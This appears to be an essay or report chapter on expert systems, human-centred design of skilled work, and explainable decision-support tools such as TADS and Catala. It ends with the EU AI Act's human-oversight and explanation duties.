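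Sutton's argument has held up very well as an account of how AI developed, and language models have since strengthened it. They handle the everyday knowledge that Cyc's staff tried to write down, without anyone entering it statement by statement. But the argument does not explain what happened to MYCIN or XCON. When MYCIN's team stopped work, no rival with more computing power had overtaken the system, and XCON was performing well when Digital decided to rewrite it. The argument better explains why so few researchers later returned to hand-built knowledge.

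The usual reply is that Sutton's lesson is about performance and doesn't settle whether people can inspect or correct the result. For example, Ken Thompson's table of chess endings was a highly successful use of computation, but two International Masters could learn nothing from it about how to play. Hand-built systems are not necessarily easier to understand, though.

XCON's maintainers could read any one of its 6,200 rules, but they found the system as a whole increasingly hard to change. Hand-built rules can be corrected only as long as someone pays to maintain them.

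### What survived

The technology lasted longest where it was no longer presented as an expert. Companies now buy its core, a store of if-then rules with an engine to apply them, as business-rule software. Datamation's *Configuring success* describes one common form, the product configurator. A company loads it with product rules and manufacturing procedures, and it checks that each order is complete and that the parts work together. XCON did the same job, and by the late 1990s a manufacturer could get a configurator as one component of a general business package.

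Such rules avoid the worst of the knowledge bottleneck because the organisation that uses them also makes them. Nobody has to get a price list or a table of compatible parts from a specialist's intuition, and when a rule differs from practice, people can consult a document to decide which is right. At AT&T, they could consult the engineering drawings. MYCIN's rules could not be checked against a comparable authority, and even the specialists who judged its prescriptions disagreed with one another.

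### Do language models make rules cheaper?

A language model can draft a formal rule from a paragraph of English in seconds, which removes much of the typing and some of the need for a programmer. The 2026 studies of translation into logic suggest that checking the draft now takes the most work, because small models often mistranslate long sentences and even large ones add premises not in the text. A person who knows the subject has to correct these errors.

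These studies measured accuracy on a fixed set of texts, so they give only indirect evidence about the hours people spend keeping a rule base correct for years. Using a model to draft rules should save the most work where a written source already exists, such as regulations or product manuals, and less where the knowledge comes out only when an expert sees a mistake, as it did with XCON. Drafting rules quickly could even add to the maintenance work, since maintainers of a faster-growing rule base would have more interactions between rules to check.

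## How was human-centred design applied to skilled work?

Knowledge that specialists could not put into words was an expensive problem for the people who built expert systems. In the 1970s and 1980s, a group of European engineers, social scientists and trade unionists argued that if part of a skill always stays with the worker, engineers should stop trying to move the skill into the machine and instead build machines for the worker to direct. Their approach, human-centred design, starts from the needs, skills and control of the people who will use a system or be affected by it. They tried it mainly in engineering workshops.

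### Architect or bee?

Mike Cooley was a design engineer and union leader at Lucas Aerospace, a British manufacturer with 18,000 workers. Social Europe's *The right to socially useful work* describes how in 1976, with thousands of jobs at risk, Cooley led the workers who drew up an alternative plan for the company. According to *Socially Useful Production*, a history of the movement that followed, the shop stewards first asked 180 outside experts and organisations for ideas and got three replies. They then sent a questionnaire to their own members, who were much more forthcoming. The Lucas Plan ran to six volumes, with designs for more than 150 products. It also proposed teams that would combine the practical knowledge of the shop floor with the theory of the design office, but management rejected the plan outright.

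Cooley's book *Architect or Bee?* (1980) takes its title from Karl Marx, who wrote that even the worst architect differs from the best bee by imagining a structure before building it. In *Human Centred Systems*, Cooley (1987) applies the comparison to HARNESS, a computer program that stored ready-made building elements. Architects could arrange these elements on a screen but could not invent new ones, so Cooley compares their work to playing with Lego.

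Cooley saw such programs as an extension of Taylorism. Frederick Winslow Taylor's "scientific management" had taken planning away from manual workers and given it to managers, who timed each job and specified how to do it. Cooley expected computers to divide a designer's work in the same way, with the machine doing the routine part and the person doing the creative part. He thought the work couldn't be divided cleanly, because designers move back and forth between calculation and judgement, and nobody can predict when a calculation will require judgement.

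Cooley's evidence that computers were deskilling designers was weak. Some architects had told a meeting that colleagues who used systems like HARNESS for two or three years struggled to find ordinary design work, because employers assumed they had lost their skills. Their account doesn't establish that these colleagues had become less skilled. Cooley also cited experiments published in 1973 in which an engineer's efficiency at a screen fell by 30–40% in the first hour and 70–80% in the second. If those figures had been typical of later equipment, computer-aided design could hardly have become standard. He called for research into whether the harm came from the technology or from the way companies used it.

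### Skill that people cannot put into words

*Tacit knowledge* is skill that people cannot fully put into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". A machinist shaping a steel shaft may hear the cut change and ease the tool back before it marks the surface. The machinist might give the rule as "Slow down if it sounds wrong", but a program could not use this without a way to recognise the wrong sound.

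In *Engineering as an Art*, the British control engineer Howard Rosenbrock (1990) cites Polanyi and argues that engineering advances through people immersed in practical problems, not through scholarly papers. In *Computerised Manufacturing and Empirical Knowledge*, Böhle and Milkau studied German machine building and concluded that a feeling for machines and materials still mattered when computers controlled the machines. Companies had given such skills no systematic attention.

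Cooley pictured an expert's knowledge as a core of facts and rules, which a program could hold, surrounded by intuition, imagination and tacit knowledge. He wrote that these outer parts "cannot or should not be reduced to a rule base", but he did not reject expert systems.

The claim that unspoken knowledge cannot be built into a computer now seems too strong. XCON's experts could state much of theirs once they saw the program make mistakes. A neural network might also learn from recordings to detect a bad cut by its sound, without anyone stating a rule, though it would be no better than the machinist at explaining how.

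"Should not" is a claim about who ought to hold a skill and answer for the result, so better machines do not refute it. It also exposes a gap in methods such as TEIRESIAS and ripple-down rules, which need a reason for every correction. A machinist who feels that a cut is going wrong needs a control that works immediately, without requiring a reason. A symbolic system for skilled work therefore has to let people overrule it even when they cannot write the missing rule.

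### Rosenbrock's two paths

Rosenbrock founded the control engineering centre at the University of Manchester Institute of Science and Technology (UMIST). He stepped down as its head in 1979 to study how automation affects society, according to the IEEE Control Systems Society's *Howard Rosenbrock*.

Cooley describes the two paths Rosenbrock saw for computers in design. On the first, programmers collect what designers know and reduce it to a series of simple choices, so that someone with less training can do the job. Rosenbrock called such a system an "automated manual" and thought it showed "a loss of nerve, a loss of belief in human abilities". MYCIN came close to this, since it chose the questions as well as the treatment.

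On the second path, the computer gives skilled people better instruments. Rosenbrock built one for engineers who design control systems, such as those that keep a chemical plant steady. The program drew graphs showing whether a proposed design was stable, how fast it responded and how sensitive it was to disturbances. An engineer who was not satisfied could use the graphs to work out what to change. The program extended earlier pencil-and-paper methods, so engineers could still use their experience of reading such graphs, with far more computing power.

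The IEEE Control Systems Society credits these methods with a crucial influence on control theory and practice, which makes them the tradition's clearest technical success. But their users were highly trained engineers whose employers already expected them to exercise judgement, while factory workers had less say over their tools.

### A lathe that the machinist programs

A lathe spins a piece of metal against a cutting tool. On an ordinary lathe, the machinist decides how to make the part and guides the tool. Numerical control moved much of this work to an office, where a programmer described the part as points, lines and surfaces and wrote commands for the tool's movements. A tape carried the commands to the machine.

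Cooley's preferred alternative was "part programming by doing", based on research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A screen shows the metal, the clamps that hold it and the cutting tool. The machinist turns a crank or moves a joystick to cut the simulated part, and the computer converts the movements into a program for the real machine, so the machinist doesn't need a programming language.

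Cooley thought large companies and funders had ignored the method for political reasons, but it also has a practical weakness, because a plain recording of a machinist's movements doesn't include the reasons for them. If the next shaft must be 10 mm longer, a programmer can change a number in a symbolic program, while the machinist may have to repeat part of the demonstration. The recording captures skill that rules would miss, but it is harder than a program for another person to check or revise.

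Rosenbrock's manufacturing project at UMIST began in the early 1980s with an application to a British research council. The project brought together engineers, a psychologist and other social scientists to design a computer-controlled lathe whose operator would not be subordinate to the machine. *Socially Useful Production* summarises the principles that Rosenbrock and others in the movement defended: workers should program machines on the shop floor, the machines should enhance their skill and initiative, and teams should schedule their own work.

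There was also a business argument for letting operators change programs. A program written in a distant office can contain mistakes that only show up at the machine. Sending it back for correction is slow, whereas an operator can deal with the problem at once.

Lisl Klein, a social scientist who described working with the engineers, reports that they took up human-centred design specifically to counter Taylorism. Many disagreements between the two professions were about timing. Engineers have to settle some features of a machine early, and by the time social scientists can see what the resulting job will be like, the important choices may be hard to reverse. Klein suggested using prototypes, simulations and systematic tests of alternatives to get round this.

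The main account of the project is a 1989 book in which its participants, including a works director, give their own views. The book is useful evidence of how such a team works, but it does not compare machinists using the new lathe with machinists using a conventional one. That comparison would be needed to show that the design preserved skill or produced better parts.

### ESPRIT project 1217

Human-centred design had its largest trial in ESPRIT, the European Community's research programme in information technology. Project 1217 aimed to build a human-centred version of computer-integrated manufacturing, in which linked computers handle design, planning and production. Cooley reports that the project had nine partners in three countries and £3.8 million of Community money over three years. Danish teams worked on design, German teams on planning and British teams on manufacturing, and the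 Greater London Enterprise Board was in charge.

Rauner, Rasmussen and Corbett (1988), in *The Social Shaping of Technology and Work*, explain how the designers tried to define a good job. They chose six dimensions: control over time, freedom to move about, contact with other people, responsibility, use and development of skill, and control over stress. Each has six levels, from 5, the most restrictive, to 0, the most flexible. Four of the levels for time and skill are roughly as follows:

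| Level | Who controls the timing | What skill the job uses |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | A program sets the pace | Physical coordination |
| 3 | Workers can vary it within the planning office's instructions, for instance by improving a machine's program | Understanding and improving one's own machining |
| 1 | The workshop organises its own time within a set period, such as 14 days | Planning towards part of a larger goal, and carrying out varied tasks |
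| 0 | The workshop organises its own time and takes part in planning production | Planning and carrying out complex work |

At level 0, teams plan their own work and take on part of the design. The scale gave engineers a concrete target, but it measures only how flexible a job is. It doesn't measure whether flexibility improves the product or whether every worker wants it. Rauner and colleagues accepted that human-centredness is "ultimately a subjective concept" and that the people affected by a system often have conflicting interests. They wanted users to take part in the design for several years rather than just attend a meeting or two.

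Rosenbrock had already explained why testing a design with workers would be hard. They might not know enough about the technical specifications to argue with the engineers. A laboratory does not reproduce the pay system or the pressure of a real factory. People may also work differently because they know someone is studying them, which psychologists call the Hawthorne effect.

CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, lists three manufacturing demonstrations:

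- At Rolls-Royce's Leavesden plant, a turning cell combined computer-controlled lathes, overhead equipment for moving parts and a computer that coordinated them.
- At the Selectro factory near Portsmouth, the cable company BICC applied human-centred principles to a small group of machines making electrical connectors.
- At the University of Bremen, software let a workshop cell do basic scheduling of its own work.

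The project also produced a program for sketching parts by hand. People could discuss and finalise a drawing, then send it electronically to a conventional design system. This suited the early stage of design, when an engineer and a machinist may want to argue over a rough shape before fixing its dimensions. The whole prototype ran on networked personal computers and used existing software wherever possible.

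According to CORDIS, the demonstrations "proved" that the approach was flexible and robust. They are evidence that engineers could build such systems and run them in factories. The claim that human skill can be more effective than total automation in some areas may well be right, but the entry gives no measurements to support it. It has no figures for output, faulty parts, training time or workers' satisfaction, and no comparison with a conventional cell.

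### After the demonstrations

Six of the partners, including Rolls-Royce and BICC, expected to sell products and services based on the project during 1990, but the approach did not become dominant in the industry. In *The Development of user-centered advanced manufacturing technology*, Corbett (1996) surveyed makers of computer-controlled machine tools in Britain, Germany and Japan. The makers served different kinds of customer but shared an essentially technology-centred view of the best design.

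The movement had also lost political support in Britain. The Conservative government elected in 1979 restricted the unions and later abolished the Greater London Council, which had backed many of the movement's projects. *Socially Useful Production* argues that the movement nevertheless influenced later participatory design. In Scandinavia, for example, the Utopia project involved unions in designing computer tools for the printing trades, and its coordinator, Pelle Ehn, acknowledged the Lucas workers' influence.

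A better machine may not have been enough in any case. In *New technology and job design*, Burnes (1988) followed nine engineering companies for three years as they introduced computer-controlled machine tools. He emphasises managers' values and competence and each company's established practices, and rejects the idea that technology determines what a job is like. This supports Cooley's view that deskilling was a choice. It also means that a manager could buy a lathe designed for shop-floor programming and still have an office write all the programs. CORDIS notes that companies installing their first human-centred system needed significant changes in organisation, culture, training and finance.

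The European Union has recently revived the ideal under the name Industry 5.0. Hermawati finds that "human-centricity" still has no clear and consistent definition, a problem Rauner and colleagues also faced in 1988.

### High automation with high control

Ben Shneiderman, an American computer scientist, argued in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that designers can automate a skill and support it at the same time. Cooley and Rosenbrock had written as though designers had to choose. Shneiderman uses separate scales for human control and automation, whereas engineers had long used a single scale from full human control to full automation, so that more of one meant less of the other. A bicycle has high human control and low automation, and an airbag has the reverse, because nobody could react fast enough to operate it. A digital camera scores high on both because it sets the focus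 and exposure, while the photographer sees a preview, chooses the picture and can change the settings.

Rosenbrock's graphs for control engineers would also score high on both scales. But the two approaches differ over the camera, whose owner has plenty of control over the picture but no longer needs to know how to set an exposure. Shneiderman would count this as good design, which it is for holiday photographs. Cooley would ask what had happened to the skill, and whether the owner could take over if the automatic settings failed.

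Applying human-centred design to skilled work matters most in industrial plants and aircraft. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, observed that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the human operator's contribution may be. Designers automate the normal running of a plant and expect the operator to take over when something unusual happens, so the operator must handle the hardest situations with little recent practice.

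Shneiderman uses the Boeing 737 MAX as an example of excessive automation. Its flight-control software, MCAS, could push the nose down when a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In 2018 and 2019, faulty sensor readings triggered it repeatedly on two flights, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. On Shneiderman's scales, MCAS combined high automation with very little human control, because pilots could hardly supervise software they did not know existed.

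Boeing kept MCAS but redesigned it to compare two sensors, act only once each time both show the nose too high, and never push harder than the pilots can counteract by pulling back on the controls. This gave pilots more control without removing the automation, as Shneiderman recommends. However, the redesign came from the accident investigations, not his framework, and regulators required new pilot training at the same time. The case illustrates the two scales well, but it cannot show that designers who use them build safer systems.

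## Which decision-support systems put these ideals to use?

A decision-support system advises a person who remains responsible for the decision. Designers in medicine and public administration have built several that show their reasons and let people overrule them, though few let users change the rules.

### What physicians asked for

Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians’ Attitudes*, surveyed 146 physicians about computer programs that give medical advice. Of these, 85 had signed up for a Stanford course on medical computing. The other 61 came from a random sample of 149 Stanford faculty members and affiliated local physicians. They rated 15 possible requirements on a scale from −2 (unimportant) to 2 (important), including these:

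| The program should... | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Explain its decisions about diagnosis and treatment | 1.42 |
| Be available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| Show an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| Simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 |
| Demand little effort to learn or use | 0.35 |
| Never make an error in planning treatment | −0.25 |
| Never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
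| Become the standard for acceptable medical practice | −0.80 |

Physicians rated explanation highest of the 15 statements. Someone who wanted a very accurate program could still disagree with the statements about accuracy, because they said "never", so their low ratings do not mean that physicians would accept a careless program. The lowest rating suggests that physicians wanted a program to advise them, not to set a standard that others could hold them to.

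Half of those who took the course answered the questionnaire again afterwards. They had become more demanding, with their average rating rising from 0.44 to 0.72, but the order of their priorities had not changed.

Everyone in the survey had some connection with Stanford, where MYCIN was built, or had chosen to attend a course there. Only 41% of the random sample replied. Teach and Shortliffe saw no reason to expect very different results nationwide, but admitted in a footnote that they could not generalise with certainty.

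Physicians can also ask for explanations in a survey without giving anything up. These physicians gave ease of use a rating of only 0.35, yet MYCIN's long consultations had helped to keep it off the wards. The survey is therefore weak evidence that explanations would lead physicians to use a program. Its recommendations also included "understandable and persuasive" explanations, but no requirement that they be faithful to the program's reasoning.

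### Guidelines as tasks and arguments

The British cognitive scientist John Fox spent much of his career on programs that give doctors reasons for their advice. *Recollections of John Fox* (Wyatt, 2022) describes an early one, the Oxford System of Medicine, which Fox's team developed with three general practitioners in the late 1980s. The system stored many thousands of medical facts separately from a handful of general rules that worked on all of them. NEOMYCIN had similarly separated medical facts from strategy.

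Fox's later work produced PROforma, a language for writing clinical guidelines in a form that a computer can run. It represents a guideline as four kinds of task:

- An *enquiry* obtains information, such as the patient's age.
- A *decision* chooses between options.
- An *action* tells someone to do something, such as take a biopsy.
- A *plan* groups other tasks and puts them in order.

*Evaluation of PROforma as a language for implementing medical guidelines* tried the language in a system for patients with high blood pressure. A program called the PROforma engine runs the guideline and records which tasks people have completed, which remain and what information they have entered.

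Fox, Khan and colleagues (2020), in *Rapid translation of clinical guidelines into executable knowledge*, describe how a decision works. The person writing the decision lists the options and the arguments for and against each one. Every argument has a condition, such as "the patient has a lump". When the condition is true of the patient, the engine records the argument as a reason, with an explanation and, if needed, the supporting evidence. It then combines the reasons into a measure of confidence in each option, which it updates as new information arrives. Arguments can just count for or against an option, or the writer can give them numerical weights if suitable data are available. A separate rule determines when the program has enough support to commit to an option.

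### Choosing a scan

Patkar, Hurt and colleagues (2006), in *Evidence-based guidelines and decision support services*, used PROforma to build TADS, a program for British clinics that assess patients with suspected breast cancer in a single visit. TADS advises on four decisions: how high the patient's genetic risk is, which scans to order, which kind of biopsy to take and what to do next.

The errors that Patkar and colleagues looked for suggest a simplified version of the decision about scans. It is only an illustration, not clinical advice. Suppose that a 41-year-old patient has symptoms and a high genetic risk, and that the program has three arguments, each worth one point:

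1. If there is a lump, the patient needs an ultrasound.
2. If a patient over 35 has symptoms and a high genetic risk, the patient needs a mammogram.
3. If there is no lump or other localised abnormality, an ultrasound is unnecessary.

The first two arguments count for any option that includes the scan they support, and against any option that omits it. The third counts against any option that includes an ultrasound.

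| Option | Total if there is a lump | Total if there is no localised abnormality |
|---|---|---|
| Both scans | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Mammogram only | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 |
| Ultrasound only | 1 − 1 = 0 | −1 − 1 = −2 |
| Neither | −1 − 1 = −2 | −1 |

The program recommends both scans if the record lists a lump and only a mammogram if it doesn't. A clinician can see that the recommendation depends on the lump, so if they have felt one that nobody recorded, they can easily find the mistake.

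The totals are easier to interpret than MYCIN's certainty factors because they don't look like probabilities, but they can count the same evidence twice. If the author added a separate argument for "the examination found a mass", the lump would add two points for an ultrasound instead of one.

### The breast clinic trial

TADS marks the options it recommends with green ticks and the others with red crosses. Clinicians can read the reasons for and against each option and follow links to the guideline and the research behind it. They can always choose a different option.

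Patkar and colleagues tested it with 24 breast clinicians, mostly consultant surgeons. Each clinician made all four decisions for ten simulated patients, five with the program's advice and five without. Half the clinicians started with the advice and half without it. The simulated patients were based on real ones from a London clinic.

| Patients for whom clinicians made... | Without advice, out of 120 | With advice, out of 120 |
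|---|---|---|
| At least one departure from the guidelines | 60 | 16 |
| A potentially critical error | 16 | 1 |
| A potentially critical error followed by discharge | 10 | 1 |

All three differences were statistically significant. One potentially critical error was failing to repeat a biopsy after an inconclusive result. The last row matters most because a colleague would be unlikely to notice an error after the clinic had sent the patient home.

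This is a large improvement, but the trial's design favored the program. The same panel of four consultants had approved TADS's rules and set the correct answers, and TADS's advice matched the panel's answers on every decision in the test. A clinician who accepted all the advice without reading the reasons would have scored perfectly, so the trial could not detect overreliance.

It also could not show whether the reasons helped, because clinicians saw the ticks and the reasons together. Clinicians were free to disagree, and they departed from the correct advice at least once for 13% of the patients. Patkar and colleagues called the results indicative, pending a full randomised trial.

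Afterwards, 11 of the clinicians were more convinced that the program would benefit patients, 10 had the same opinion as before and 2 were less convinced.

### From trials to hospitals

MATE, a later system from the same line of work, supports meetings where specialists from several disciplines plan breast cancer treatment. *Cancer Multidisciplinary Team Meetings* describes how MATE compares a patient's record with guidelines and research, then makes suggestions with links to their sources. In an evaluation of 984 cases at the Royal Free Hospital in London, 97% of MATE's recommendations followed the guidelines, compared with 93.2% of the team's. MATE also identified 61% more patients who might be eligible for clinical trials.

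The first result mainly shows that MATE encodes the guidelines correctly. A team may have good reasons to depart from a guideline, and the evaluation did not establish whether patients did better. The second result is more clearly useful, because checking every patient against every trial's entry conditions is tedious and busy people can easily skip it. The hospital had put MATE into routine use by 2012.

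*A Canonical Theory of Dynamic Decision-Making* lists another routine use of PROforma, in the system that assessed callers to NHS Direct, a British telephone health service. MYCIN was never used routinely. However, routine use alone does not show that PROforma's advice was good or that anyone read the reasons for it.

PROforma also makes it fairly quick to write rules when a guideline already exists. In 2020 Fox and colleagues took about three weeks to turn published advice on COVID-19 into a demonstration with eight main decisions. The demonstration was incomplete and not intended for patients. Deontics, a company that Fox founded, built a separate COVID-19 system for the emergency department of a Liverpool hospital. Connecting it to the hospital's records was much harder than writing the rules. A similar problem had ended the use of PEIRS in Sydney. Fox and colleagues report no results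 for patients in Liverpool.

Some researchers have offered argument-based advice directly to patients. EQRbot, a 2023 chatbot, presents treatment advice as an argument and lets the patient ask about its premises. Its designers compared it with earlier chatbots, but that comparison does not show whether patients understand their treatment better or make better choices. The evidence for such advisers is much weaker than that for TADS, which was at least tested in a controlled trial with its intended users.

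### Writing law as code

Tax and benefit laws are good candidates for symbolic systems because their rules are already written down, but they are hard to program. A law typically states a general rule and then adds exceptions, sometimes in a distant article. In most programming languages, the programmer has to merge the exceptions into the general rule, so the code no longer follows the order of the law and a lawyer can't easily check the code against it.

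Catala is a programming language designed to avoid this. *CUTECat* (2024) explains that its main building block, the default term, follows default logic, a formal system for rules with exceptions. A default term can be written as:

$$\langle\, e_1, \dots, e_n \mid c : r \,\rangle$$

Here *r* is the result of the general rule, *c* is the condition for applying it, and $e_1$ to $e_n$ are the exceptions, which can have exceptions of their own. The program checks the exceptions first:

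- If exactly one exception applies, its result replaces *r*.
- If no exception applies and *c* is true, the result is *r*.
- If no exception applies and *c* is false, the term gives no result.
- If two or more exceptions apply, the program reports a conflict instead of choosing between them.

Programmers write each piece of code beside the legal text it implements, and work through the law together with lawyers.

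French family allowances provide a simple example. Article L521-1 of the social security code makes the allowance payable from the second dependent child. In overseas departments such as Réunion, a family qualifies from the first child. The minimum number of children is therefore a default term with one exception:

$$\langle\, \langle\, \text{lives in an overseas department} : 1 \,\rangle \mid \text{true} : 2 \,\rangle$$

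A family in Lyon has one child. The exception doesn't apply, so the minimum is two children and the family gets no allowance. An otherwise identical family in Réunion falls under the exception, so the minimum is one and the family qualifies. An official can trace the refusal in Lyon to Article L521-1, the number of children and the place of residence.

The family could dispute the decision in three ways, and different people would have to respond to each. If the agency has missed a child, a caseworker can correct the record. If the code misstates the article, a programmer and a lawyer have to fix it. If the family thinks parents in Lyon deserve the same treatment as parents in Réunion, only the legislature can make that change. A pathologist using ripple-down rules can add an exception whenever a conclusion looks wrong, but a caseworker who did the same would be changing the law.

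### Errors in the code and in the law

*Catala* (2021) reports that its team wrote the whole calculation of French family benefits in the Catala language. The program is about 1,500 lines long, including the text of the law. Its results matched those of the French government's online simulator in every case the team tested.

The team also compared it with the same calculation in OpenFisca, an open-source system for computing taxes and benefits, which takes 365 lines of Python. Reading the OpenFisca code closely, they found a discrepancy that they describe as a bug in OpenFisca. The shorter program was not more reliable, though a single discrepancy is not enough to tell which method produces fewer errors overall.

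Close reading can miss errors, even with a lawyer present. *CUTECat* points out that Catala programs can still crash, for instance by dividing by zero, and presents a tool that tests them. The tool runs a program on one case, records the conditions that determined the path taken, then works out which other cases would take a different path and tries those. If a formula divided a sum by the number of adults in a household, the tool could find the case with no adults before such a household applied.

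*Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law* (2024) deals with ambiguities in legal rules about dates. Suppose a family must claim a benefit within one month of 31 January. February has no 31st, so the deadline in an ordinary year could be 28 February or 1 March. Software often picks one without telling anyone. Catala programs can specify how to round the date where a legal source settles the question. Where none does, a checker tries to establish whether the choice could change the result. The choice doesn't affect a family that applies on 10 February, but it determines whether a family that applies on 1 March is on time.

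The program can alert lawyers to the conflicting dates before a family loses money over them, but it cannot determine which date is right, because that is a legal question.

An online simulator has used the family benefits program to estimate what a household should receive, but it doesn't decide claims. The tests measured whether the code was correct, not whether families understood the results or whether an agency using the code would make fewer mistakes or handle appeals better.

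### Who can see, change and overrule the rules

The systems share a commitment to readable reasons but divide control in different ways:

| System | Who can see the reasons | Who can change the rules | Who can overrule the result | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TADS | Clinicians | Developers, with review by four consultants | The clinician | Departures from guidelines for simulated patients |
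| MATE | The cancer team | Developers, working from guidelines | The team | Agreement with guidelines, and patients found for trials |
| EQRbot | Patients | Developers | Patients, who can decline the advice | Comparison with other chatbots |
| Catala's family benefits program | Anyone who reads the code and the law beside it | Programmers and lawyers, within the law | The agency that decides the claim | Agreement with existing software |

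None of these systems lets its everyday users change the rules, so they only partly realize McCarthy's idea of improving a program by telling it things. A clinician can ignore TADS's advice about one patient, but the program will give the same advice about the next. This restriction makes sense because a rule that one clinician adds would affect other clinicians' patients.

Fox and colleagues propose a compromise in which groups of specialists would own the rules for their part of medicine. Each new version would record where a change came from and the evidence for it. The rules would have to be clear enough for professionals with no interest in programming to criticise. This would keep individual users from changing the rules directly while giving their profession control over them.

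### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, includes duties on human oversight and explanation. They apply mainly to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as deciding who is eligible for public benefits. Annex I covers AI in regulated products, including some medical devices. The current wording, which appears in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), imposes four main duties:

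- *Article 13.* The provider must make the system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it properly.
- *Article 14.* People must be able to oversee the system effectively. They must be in a position to understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.
- *Article 26.* The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.
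- *Article 86.* If a decision based on an Annex III system significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask for an explanation. It must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

A July 2026 amendment to the Act, published on EUR-Lex, does not change the wording of these four articles but postpones the first three. They will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I products from 2 August 2028. Systems already in use before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

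The amendment did not postpone Article 86, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the article that classes systems as high-risk under Annex III does not apply until December 2027, so the right to an explanation will probably have little practical effect before then.

None of these articles requires a system to reason with rules or produce a trace. An agency could use an opaque model if trained staff could interpret and reverse its output and the agency could explain its decisions. Article 86 sets no test of faithfulness, so a post-hoc explanation might be enough, although a court could decide that a misleading one was not "meaningful", as the article requires. The article also gives people no right to change the system's rules. Article 14 comes closest to addressing the concerns of researchers who study overreliance, but the power to reverse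 an output does not help an official who fails to notice that it is wrong.

The Act's rules do depend on a system's form in a few places. If developers did not train a system on data, the data-quality requirements apply only to the test data. The 2026 amendment also adds a category for symbolic AI and expert systems to the list that authorities will use to record which technologies each inspection body is qualified to assess.

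The Act may not cover the simplest symbolic systems. Its introductory text includes programs that draw inferences from encoded knowledge, but excludes those that only execute rules defined entirely by people. TADS seems closer to the first description and a benefits calculator written in Catala to the second, though the boundary is unclear. If the calculator is excluded, a family that it wrongly refuses would have no right to an explanation under Article 86 and would have to rely on other law, even though the Act would cover an opaque model doing the same job.

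Providers also have little detailed guidance. Under the Act, a system that follows the EU's official technical standards is presumed to comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one standard, on quality management, and are still working on the others. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and argues that the amendments mainly gave the EU more time.
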